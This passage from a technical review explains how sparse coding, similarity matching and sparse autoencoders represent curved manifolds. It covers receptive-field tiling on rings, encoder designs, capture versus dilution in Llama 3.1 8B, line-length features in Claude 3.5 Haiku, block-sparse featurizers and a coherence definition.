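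### When sparse codes become local

Yu and Zhang left open the question of when sparse codes are local. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a partial answer for very large dictionaries. Dorrell studies the optimal solutions of the L1 objective, with non-negative activations and feature vectors of length 1, and does not consider the limits of any particular encoder. As the dictionary grows, its categories become finer, until every ray of the data has its own feature. A ray is a half-line from the origin, so the inputs on it point in the same direction and differ only in size.

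Features like these are as narrow as possible in direction, so they are local in a sense. But the mathematical argument covers dictionaries with at least *N*(*N* + 1)/2 features for *N* inputs, or 500,500 features for a thousand inputs, which Dorrell calls unrealistic. Such a dictionary would also represent a continuous shape poorly, because if each ray activates only its own feature, no two features overlap, and their nerve is a set of isolated points whatever the shape of the data.

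Real sparse autoencoders show a milder form of the same trend, known as feature splitting. In one example Dorrell cites, a small autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. A wider dictionary tends to make features more specific. But the L1 penalty has no term for distance, so how local the features become depends on the data and the size of the dictionary.

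### Matching similarities instead of penalizing activity

Local coordinate coding adds distance to a sparsity penalty. In 2018, Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues showed in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* that the penalty is unnecessary. They wanted to explain why so many neurons in the brain have localized receptive fields, and started from the premise that similar inputs should produce similar outputs.

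They measure the similarity of two inputs by their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For inputs of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. If *y* and *y*′ are the network's outputs for inputs *x* and *x*′, the objective is to minimize

Σ (*x*·*x*′ − α − *y*·*y*′)²

over all pairs of inputs, where α is a threshold and no entry of *y* may be negative. Each *y* is a row of the activation matrix. The output similarity should therefore match the amount by which the input similarity exceeds the threshold.

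When α = 0.45 and two inputs are 30 degrees apart, their similarity is 0.87, so their outputs should have a dot product of about 0.42. This requires at least one feature that is active for both. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, the similarity is 0 and the target is −0.45. Non-negative outputs can't have a negative dot product, so the closest they can get is 0. A sum of non-negative terms is 0 only if every term is 0, so dissimilar inputs like these can't share any active features.

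This argument requires nonnegative outputs. If negative values were allowed, the outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have a dot product of 0 even though both features are active for both inputs. Without the sign restriction and the threshold, the best solution is the one found by principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. On a circle, those projections are cosine waves that extend all the way round.

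For the mathematical analysis, Sengupta and colleagues use a simpler objective, which Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, explain one pair at a time. Each pair of inputs contributes

(α − *x*·*x*′)(*y*·*y*′)

and there is a limit on the length of each output. Sharing features lowers the total for a pair above the threshold and raises it for a pair below. Unlike the L1 penalty, this total distinguishes between the two designs for six inputs on a circle. With α = 0.45, it is −7.2 for the contiguous design and 4.8 for the other one, and lower is better.

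The objective's solution depends on the data. If the inputs form well-separated groups, with every similarity above α within a group and below α between groups, the best solution assigns one feature to each group. A continuous manifold has no such separation. On a circle with the same threshold, an input at 50 degrees counts as similar to inputs at both 0 and 100 degrees, but those two are dissimilar to each other. The features then tile the manifold, and each input belongs partly to several overlapping groups, which Pehlevan and Chklovskii describe as soft clustering.

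### The solution on a ring

Sengupta and colleagues derive a condition that every optimal feature must satisfy. The feature's response to an input *x* is proportional to

Σ (*x*·*x*′ − α) × (response to *x*′)

added up over all inputs *x*′, or zero if that sum is negative. If the feature responds to inputs similar to *x*, this raises its response to *x*, and if it responds to dissimilar inputs, this lowers it.

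For inputs spread evenly around a ring, the condition almost determines the shape of the receptive field. The similarity of the inputs at angles θ and θ′ is cos(θ − θ′). The first part of the sum is therefore a combination of cosine waves that all have the same frequency, and any such combination is itself a single cosine wave. The second part, α times the total response, is the same for every θ. So the response has to be a cosine wave minus a constant, cut off where it would become negative:

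response(θ) = *A* × max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ)

Here φ is the feature's preferred angle, *A* sets the height of its peak, and ψ is half the width of its receptive field. The other features have the same shape but peak at other points on the ring.

This receptive field is a single unbroken arc, so the feature is contiguous as well as localized. Putting the formula back into the condition shows how the threshold sets the width:

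| Threshold α | Angle at which two inputs are exactly as similar as α | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 33° | 60° |
| 0.66 | 48° | 90° |
| 0.45 | 63° | 120° |
| 0 | 90° | 180° |

For any threshold between 0 and 1, the arcs are narrower than 180 degrees. If there are enough of them to cover the ring, they meet the conditions of the nerve theorem, so the circle can be recovered from their overlaps. The features are also sparse without a sparsity penalty. With a threshold of 0.45, each is inactive on about two thirds of the ring.

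The table also shows that the rule about dissimilar inputs has exceptions when there are many inputs. At the same threshold, two inputs 100 degrees apart are well below the required similarity, but both fit inside a field 120 degrees wide. A feature centred halfway between them responds to each at 29 per cent of its peak. This happens because the objective sums over all pairs, and the benefit of more overlap between close neighbours outweighs the penalty for a little overlap at the edges.

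The derivation assumes so many inputs that they form a continuous ring, and it shows only that the truncated cosine meets a necessary condition for optimality. Sengupta and colleagues therefore also solved the problem numerically with a finite number of inputs and features. The computed receptive fields closely matched truncated cosines and tiled the ring.

### Less regular shapes and real images

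The same approach works for some other highly symmetric shapes. On a sphere, each feature responds to a round cap centred on its preferred point. On the set of all 3D rotations of an object, each feature responds to orientations within a certain angle of its preferred one. Symmetry simplifies the mathematics because moving one receptive field around the manifold can produce all the others.

For less regular data the evidence is mostly numerical. Sengupta and colleagues took points along the outline of a rabbit and gradually smoothed it into a circle. The features were localized and tiled the curve over a wide range of shapes. They also bunched points on a circle more and more tightly. The features still tiled the circle when the bunching was moderate, but gradually turned into separate clusters with no overlap when it was strong. Too few features might have a similar effect, so they allowed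 at least as many features as inputs, which would take a lot of computation for a large data set.

They also tried a variant of the objective on real images. One data set had 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles, each made up of 23,028 numbers. The features covered the sequence of views with overlapping receptive fields, and the arrangement of the outputs followed the teapot's orientation. Another data set contained handwritten zeros. Its outputs were arranged by properties such as slant and elongation, and each feature covered a patch of that arrangement. These results come from plots in which the receptive fields look contiguous, but a flat plot of high-dimensional outputs can hide gaps.

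Dot products depend on where the origin is, which is a drawback in practice. Adding the same vector to every input, as when every image is brightened equally, changes all the similarities even though the shape of the data stays the same. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching*, a 2026 paper based on work from 2023, removes this dependence by requiring the similarities between each output and all the outputs to add up to the same fixed total. Shifting the data then changes the objective only by a constant, so the best solution stays the same.

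The 2026 method is an online algorithm, so it handles one input at a time and doesn't need to store all the pairwise similarities. The 2018 work also had an online version, but without the new requirement. With 100 features, the new algorithm learned localized receptive fields that tiled rings and rabbit-shaped curves, including a ring with unevenly spaced points.

When the same algorithm learned from small patches of colour photographs, its sparsest setting produced features resembling the edge detectors of classic sparse coding. The paper presents it as a strength that one objective can cluster data, tile a manifold or learn a dictionary of parts, but this versatility also means that the objective guarantees tiling only for some kinds of data.

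Gaukstad and colleagues, whose coherence loss has a similar aim, see the main difference from Sengupta and colleagues' 2018 work in what each method is meant to guarantee. The 2018 work characterizes the shape of the receptive fields. Coherence also requires the features, treated as points, to have a topology compatible with that of the samples.

### Laplacian sparse coding

Another early method kept the L1 penalty and added a term that makes the codes of neighbouring inputs more similar. *Local features are not lonely* (2010) introduced it for image classification, because sparse coding sometimes gave very different codes to nearly identical pieces of an image. *Laplacian sparse coding, Hypergraph Laplacian sparse coding, and applications* (2013) attributes the problem to coding each input independently with a dictionary that offers many alternatives, and extends the method from pairs to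 larger groups of similar inputs. Mairal and colleagues write the extra term as μ Σ *W*ᵢⱼ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖², where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the codes of two inputs, *W*ᵢⱼ is large if the inputs are similar, and μ sets the term's weight. Both papers report better image classification than with ordinary sparse coding, so this method was also judged by prediction. The term penalizes abrupt edges in a receptive field, which brings it closer to connectedness than to localization. If *W*ᵢⱼ links only neighbours on a ring, a feature that is simply on or off is penalized for two edges if its field is one arc and for four if its field is in two pieces. The penalty is the same for an arc of 300 degrees as for one of 50 degrees, and doesn't depend on how far apart two pieces are. The term is less effective at preventing separate pieces when responses are graded, because a feature can rise and fall gently in two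 distant places with very little penalty.

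## What sparse autoencoders do with curved structure in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn contiguous features even though its sparsity penalty does not require them. Its encoder limits the possible shapes of a receptive field, and its loss can fall when several features each cover part of a curved manifold. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, many SAE features do respond to one stretch of a manifold. But their receptive fields vary in size and overlap irregularly, so some researchers try to interpret groups of features instead.

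### How the encoder shapes a receptive field

A standard encoder gives each feature a score, *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the input, *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a learned bias. In the simplest design, the ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, so the feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. JumpReLU, a later design, also sets small positive scores to zero, which moves the boundary but keeps it flat.

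A half-space always gives a contiguous feature on a circle. For a unit circle centred at the origin, the score at angle θ is |*w*| cos(θ − φ) + *b*, where φ is the direction of *w*. Setting negative scores to zero gives the same truncated cosine that Sengupta and colleagues derived for similarity matching. With *b* = −0.5|*w*|, for instance, the feature responds to an arc 120 degrees wide.

This guarantee does not hold for manifolds that wind more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a half-space is convex, but the part of it that contains data need not be. For example, a vertical plane that slices a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, from top to bottom leaves part of every turn on each side. A ReLU feature on a helix with ten turns can therefore have a receptive field in ten separate pieces.

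A TopK encoder keeps only the *K* largest scores, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which features are active depends only on the input's direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature's receptive field as a union of pyramid-shaped regions with their tips at the origin.

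Such a union can have gaps, even on a circle. Suppose *K* = 2 and there are three features without biases. Feature A points to 0 degrees, B to 40 degrees and C to −40 degrees, and the weight vectors of B and C are twice as long as A's. At 0 degrees, B and C both score higher than A, so A is inactive. Moving away from 0 degrees in either direction, the score of B or C falls below A's, and A becomes active. A's receptive field therefore consists of two arcs, from about 22 to 90 degrees on each side, with a gap around 0 degrees, where A's score is highest.

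### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK suits concepts that differ in direction and all need the same number of features. The researchers designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to relax both assumptions.

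In SpaDE, each feature has a prototype, a point in the input space. The feature's score is minus the squared distance from the input to the prototype, multiplied by a scale factor. The sparsemax function then subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the results add up to 1. For example, with prototypes at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and a scale factor of 1, the input 1.2 has scores of −1.44, −0.04, −0.64 and −3.24. Sparsemax subtracts −0.84, which gives activations of 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so only the two nearest prototypes are active. Training also uses the distance-weighted penalty from local coordinate coding, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

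| Encoder | A feature is active if | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its score is above zero | half-space |
| JumpReLU | its score is above a learned threshold | half-space |
| TopK | its score is positive and among the *K* largest | union of pyramids, possibly in several pieces |
| SpaDE | its prototype is close to the input, compared with the other prototypes | flexible patch |

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the four designs on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every point in one cluster and no others. On a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1. On a cluster that no straight line could separate, they scored no more than 0.5. SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both clusters, and TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

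A second test used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK activates *K* features for every input, so it explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *K* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions. SpaDE's features were also the most selective in two tests on neural networks, one on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and the other on ten classes of photograph in the vision model DINOv2.

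The concepts in these tests are mutually exclusive, since each word has one part of speech and each photograph belongs to one class. An activation in a language model usually combines many concepts, which is harder for SpaDE. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part for the day of the week and a part for one of ten temperatures. An SAE that adds up directions can represent these activations with 17 features, seven for the days and ten for the temperatures. Each SpaDE prototype corresponds to a whole activation, so covering every combination takes 70 prototypes.

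In a related result, Bhalla and colleagues prove that if activations are sums of points from two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, and the second manifold stays away from the origin, prototypes that closely cover the sums can't also lie close to the first manifold. When they trained SpaDE on Llama's activations, it explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while five more conventional designs each explained at least 84 per cent. SpaDE gives good evidence that the encoder affects which receptive fields are possible, but it is not yet a practical replacement for other SAEs on language.

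### Why tiling a circle lowers the loss

Training favours whichever receptive fields give the lowest loss among those the encoder can produce. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four features were enough to represent the circle, but the total loss kept falling slightly as they added more, and levelled off only after dozens. Each feature responded to an arc of the circle, and the arcs narrowed as the number of features grew.

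An SAE that uses more features to represent a circle needs less total activation per point on average. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the features' decoder vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, and the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest vectors. A point that lies on a decoder vector needs an activation of 1. With four features, a point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. More features leave smaller gaps, so the average total approaches its minimum of 1.

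| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Width of each receptive field | Average L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 1.01 |

The L1 penalty favours contiguous features on a circle, even though it contains no term for distance. This is because nearby points have similar directions, so a feature that suits one point also suits its neighbours.

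Michaud and colleagues worry that using many features on a curved structure leaves fewer for other concepts, because an SAE has a limited number. In their model, only the first feature for a concept that is simply present or absent lowers the loss. If the concept occurs in a fraction *p* of samples, the reduction is *p*(1 − λ), where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. Suppose that λ = 0.1 and the circle occurs in a tenth of samples. By the table's figures, going from four features to eight on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.0005 per extra feature. A feature for a new concept would lower the loss by less than that if the concept occurred in fewer than about 6 samples in 10,000.

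Whether tiling takes up too much of a large SAE depends on how quickly concepts become rarer, from the most common to the least, and how quickly the gains from tiling shrink. If the gains shrink slowly enough, tiling takes up a growing share of the features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features used most of them to tile a single very common manifold and covered only 3 million concepts.

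Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the two rates for a real network. They also found that when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss soon levelled off. A likely reason is that a ReLU feature's threshold is fixed. A feature that covers an arc of about 50 degrees at a distance of 0.5 covers more than 150 degrees at a distance of 2, so it can't be a narrow tile at both distances.

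### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues set out to describe all the ways an SAE can represent a manifold. They model each activation as the sum of points from a few of the many manifolds the network uses. Each manifold has its own dimension and lies in a subspace whose dimension may be larger. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but lies in a two-dimensional plane.

In the most economical arrangement, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features spans the manifold's subspace and is active at every point on the manifold. Two features with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ capture a circle if the decoder subtracts a constant to move the centre back to the origin. Each feature is active almost everywhere on the circle, so neither is localized, and both are needed to determine the angle. Capture is therefore the opposite of what Gaukstad and colleagues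 want from coherent features.

If an SAE spends more features on a manifold than its subspace has dimensions, the features can specialize in different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of this:

- **Shattering:** each feature responds to its own small patch, the patches barely overlap, and only one or a few features are active at any point.
- **Dilution:** each point activates a larger subset of features, the subsets for different points overlap heavily, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

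They also prove that low reconstruction error leads to capture if some group of *k* features spans the manifold's *k*-dimensional subspace and the decoder vectors of all the features are close to perpendicular. For a circle, no two decoder vectors may have a cosine larger than one third. Eight tiles on a circle don't meet this condition, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. The proof assumes an ideal encoder that searches for the best features, whereas a trained encoder computes its scores in one step.

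To see which arrangement training produces, they built a data set from 48 known manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same typical size so that none would dominate the loss. Each sample was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, with *K* ranging from 3 to 25.

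Their main measure, restricted *R*², is the share of a manifold's variance that a small set of chosen features can reconstruct. The SAE has captured the manifold if this share is close to 1 when the number of features equals the dimension of the subspace. They also counted the features active on at least a tenth of each manifold and measured how far apart the points in each receptive field were.

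Low values of *K* led to shattering, intermediate values to capture and high values to dilution, in which many redundant features were active for each point. Capture was best near *K* = 4, which is surprisingly low. The subspaces of four manifolds together have about ten dimensions on average, so four active features can't capture all four manifolds at once. In a separate analysis, the clearest groups of features appeared when *K* was between 8 and 16. The experiment is stronger evidence that the three arrangements exist than it is for any exact boundary between them.

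### Curved structure in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then looked for the same arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the activations after layer 19, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. To trace out manifolds, they filled in templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with a range of values. Besides the cycle of days, they found temperatures and ages along lines, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface.

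These shapes affect what the model does. Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average position for one value to the average position for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and let the model continue. The next-token probabilities changed smoothly along the way.

They trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of text: L1-penalised, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK shares its budget of active features across a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka trains nested sets of features of increasing size. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features. The main analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, so poor reconstruction can't account for the results.

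None of the five designs achieved compact capture. Bhalla and colleagues added features to the reconstruction of each manifold one at a time, starting with those that explained the most variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that the SAEs dilute these manifolds across many partly redundant features.

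Individual features often looked local. As the year in the template changed, a typical feature's activation rose and fell smoothly over a limited period that overlapped with those of other features. Adding features one by one rebuilt the manifold in nearly straight segments. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, reports in its blog post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the temperature manifold and a feature for extreme heat at the other. But most of the SAEs also had non-local features for the last digit of a year, which are active once every ten years.

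This is the most direct evidence on whether sparsity produces contiguous features in a language model, and it shows that sparsity does so only some of the time. Bhalla and colleagues did not check whether the receptive fields were connected, and they plotted the features that contribute most to a few manifolds chosen in advance. The templates also keep the rest of the sentence nearly constant, so the plots can't show whether a feature that responds to one period on the manifold of years also responds to unrelated text.

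A comparison between SAEs suggests that the manifold is more stable across SAEs than the individual features are. Decoder vectors from different SAEs matched poorly, as did their activations on random text, but their activations on the points of a single manifold were strongly aligned. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. A circle has no natural starting point, so two SAEs can divide it into features differently and both reconstruct it well.

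### Features that count characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a much tidier tiling in a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens with no information about their length, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

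To find the features involved, Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reads several layers of a model at once. Ten of the features tracked the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and two were active together at most positions. The ranges were wider further along the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells.

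The features lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, like a smooth curve approximated by short, nearly straight pieces.

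The curve also affects the model's behaviour. Removing the subspace that contains it greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, altering the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, so extra capacity did not produce a finer tiling in this case, despite the concern that larger SAEs will cut manifolds into ever finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tiling begins from a fixed point at the start of the line. There was some splitting, however, as three features covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but activated on different line widths.

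The features were hard to identify even though they were contiguous. The researchers at first saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and they could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only in tests on the synthetic text, where the researchers knew every character count. The features were still essential, because an earlier attempt to find the mechanism without them had made little progress.

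Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The features are available automatically, but they split one quantity into many interacting parts, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve gives a simpler description, for example of how an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve to line up with another. But the researchers found the curve only because they had learned from the features what to look for.

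### Grouping features by co-activation

If a manifold is spread over many features, one remedy is to train an ordinary SAE and then work out which features belong together. The obvious method, grouping features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, works poorly for a curve. With eight evenly spaced features on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, features a quarter turn apart 0, and opposite features −1. Two unrelated features also have a cosine near 0, so the method can't distinguish them from a pair a quarter turn apart on the same circle. Capture has the same problem, because the features that span a subspace may be perpendicular.

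Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active instead. Counting how often two features are active together can mislead, since features for ice cream and sunburn may coincide only because both accompany hot weather. To separate direct from indirect links, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each feature *i* as a switch *s*ᵢ that is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not, and gives each combination of switches a probability

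*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. With all the other features taken into account, the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For example, if hot weather fully explains why ice cream and sunburn coincide, their coupling is zero.

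The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. In capture, the features are always active together, so their couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, the couplings are mostly negative, because a feature for Monday is inactive when a feature for Thursday is active. Dilution produces a mix of positive and negative couplings. The method ignores the sign when it forms groups, so two features that consistently exclude each other count as related.

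Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of relatedness between features, using the three most important features for each of the colour, day and temperature manifolds in Llama. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity between decoder vectors and simple correlation between activations did not. However, the test involved only nine features. The conditional probability of one feature being active when another is active worked about as well as the Ising couplings, so it's not clear that the more elaborate Ising model is necessary.

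The full method builds a graph of the features, with the couplings as links, and searches the graph for tightly connected communities. Applied to one of the Llama SAEs without any labels, it recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that the researchers had not known about, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups. Their theory implies that the groups are easiest to find in capture or shattering and hardest in dilution, so their results are evidence against irregular tiling more than against tiling in general. A loss such as COH, which favours localized features, might make the groups easier to find even though it moves an SAE further from capture.

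### Training blocks of features together

Another option is to build the groups into the SAE. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the features into blocks of equal size and apply sparsity to whole blocks. One version of their block-sparse featurizer computes the norm of each block's activation vector, keeps the *K* blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Activations within an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so a block needs only two dimensions to represent a circle around the origin.

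The magnitude of a block's activation vector indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the vector's individual values give the position within the concept. But a single value has no fixed meaning, because rotating the block's axes gives an equally good description. To choose useful axes, Fel and colleagues look for the directions in which the block's output varies most.

They tested the method on sums of known manifolds, as Bhalla and colleagues had done. The best-matching block reconstructed 93 to 97 per cent of a manifold's variance on average, depending on the version, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. Because the data fitted the method's assumptions exactly, the test shows that blocks can recover such manifolds if they exist, but doesn't establish that networks contain them.

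Fel and colleagues compared methods on a real network, the vision model DINOv3, by measuring how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits specify which features are active. Choosing 12 active features out of 3,000 takes about 110 bits, but choosing 4 three-feature blocks out of 1,000 takes only about 35. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features on DINOv3, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

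Their clearest example concerns InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier research had found that some of its neurons respond to curves at particular orientations and that SAE features fill in the orientations between them. Each of these neurons and features covers a narrow range of orientations. A single block covered all of them and represented the full circle as one connected region. The block is contiguous in that sense, but its activation as a whole indicates only that a curve is present. The values inside the block give the curve's orientation.

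The block also showed structure that was not visible in the separate detectors. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, one part of the block's output completes one cycle, another completes two and a third completes three. These parts account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The part with two cycles is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some known curve detectors respond twice in a full turn.

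Block-sparse featurizers do not always represent a manifold within a single block. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained these models on sums of 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds. For comparison, they grouped the features of an ordinary SAE after training. They measured the average share of variance recovered (*R*²) when the manifolds occurred independently and when some tended to occur together.

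| Method | Independent manifolds | Correlated manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with the better of two grouping methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping afterwards recovered much of the difference, but less when manifolds occurred together. Neither grouping method was the Ising model, so the comparison does not show how well the Ising model would have done.

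Some manifolds were split between two blocks, and which ones were split varied between training runs. The two blocks usually represented nearly perpendicular components of the manifold instead of separate regions. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. A new selection rule, which stops blocks with overlapping directions from being active together, raised the share of curved manifolds recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most concepts were still spread over several blocks.

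The evidence for blocks comes from artificial data and vision models, so it does not show how well they would work on Llama's representations of days or years. In the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say they expect other kinds of model to need their own variants of the method.

### Describing curves with polynomials

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) takes a different approach, with evidence from a language model. Each feature in a bilinear autoencoder is the product of two weighted sums of the input, (*l*·*x*)(*r*·*x*). A sum of such features can describe a curved shape. For example, *x*₁² + *x*₂² is the sum of two features, and it has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of input values rather than the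 input itself.

Because these expressions are polynomials, researchers can work out from the weights alone which features interact and which subspace a group of features describes. They need data only to plot the result. Dooms and Gauderis trained the autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and selected groups of strongly interacting features. One group arranged the first digits of years in a circle centred away from the origin, and another arranged shades of meaning of the word "new" in a triangle.

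The researchers inspected about 50 candidate groups. Most of the concepts were mainly linear, with one or a few directions standing out from a cloud of weak activations, but roughly half the groups also showed some nonlinear structure. The researchers judged this by eye and published the examples they found most interesting. They left it to future work to test whether changing an activation along one of these shapes changes the model's output in the expected way.

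## Coherence: the definition and what it guarantees

Ising couplings and block-sparse featurizers handle scattered features by grouping them. Coherence is instead a condition on individual features. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if a matrix is coherent enough, its samples and its features, each treated as a point cloud, have similar shapes. The definition uses only averages and squared distances. But it does not refer to the inputs, and the theorem is too weak to guarantee a matching loop even for an ideal tiling of a circle.

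### Typical samples and typical features

Suppose the activation matrix *M* has *m* samples and *n* features. Sample *i* is the row *r*ᵢ, a list of *n* numbers, and feature *j* is the column *c*ⱼ, a list of *m* numbers. The two lists have different lengths, so we can't directly measure the distance between a sample and a feature. Gaukstad and colleagues therefore translate each sample into an average of features and each feature into an average of samples.

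The averages need weights. In the experiments, these come from the squared activations:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *M*ᵢⱼ² / (sum of the squares in row *i*)

*v*ᵢⱼ = *M*ᵢⱼ² / (sum of the squares in column *j*)

The weights *w* for each sample add up to 1, as do the weights *v* for each feature. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest responses. If a sample activates two features with strengths 3 and 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1; without squaring, they would be 0.75 and 0.25. The definition allows other weightings, but every row and column must contain at least one non-zero entry.

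Two functions, called barycentric maps, then give the translations:

φ(*r*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼ

ψ(*c*ⱼ) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢ

ψ(*c*ⱼ) is the typical sample for feature *j*, and φ(*r*ᵢ) is the typical feature for sample *i*. In a supermarket's records, ψ(bread) is the average basket of the people who buy bread, with more weight on those who buy a lot of it. φ(Ann) is the average sales record of the products that Ann buys.

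A weighted average is also the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the points being averaged, called the Fréchet mean. For straight-line distance, it has the simple formula above, so it is quick to compute during training. Gaukstad and colleagues chose that distance for this reason, and acknowledge that it may work less well in high dimensions.

### Locality and covering

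Coherence limits four quantities, two for each sample and two for each feature. All of them are weighted averages of squared distances.

| Quantity | Formula | It is small if |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of sample *i* | Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖*c*ⱼ − φ(*r*ᵢ)‖² | the features active for the sample are similar to one another |
| Variance of feature *j* | Σᵢ *v*ᵢⱼ ‖*r*ᵢ − ψ(*c*ⱼ)‖² | the samples that activate the feature are similar to one another |
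| Covering of sample *i* | Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖*r*ᵢ − ψ(*c*ⱼ)‖² | the sample is close to the typical samples of its features |
| Covering of feature *j* | Σᵢ *v*ᵢⱼ ‖*c*ⱼ − φ(*r*ᵢ)‖² | the feature is close to the typical features of its samples |

A matrix is ε-local if no variance exceeds ε, ε-covered if no covering value does, and ε-coherent if it is both. A single sample or feature with a variance or covering value above ε is therefore enough to violate the bound. A matrix with 1,000 samples and 256 features has 2,512 of these quantities, all of which must be at most ε.

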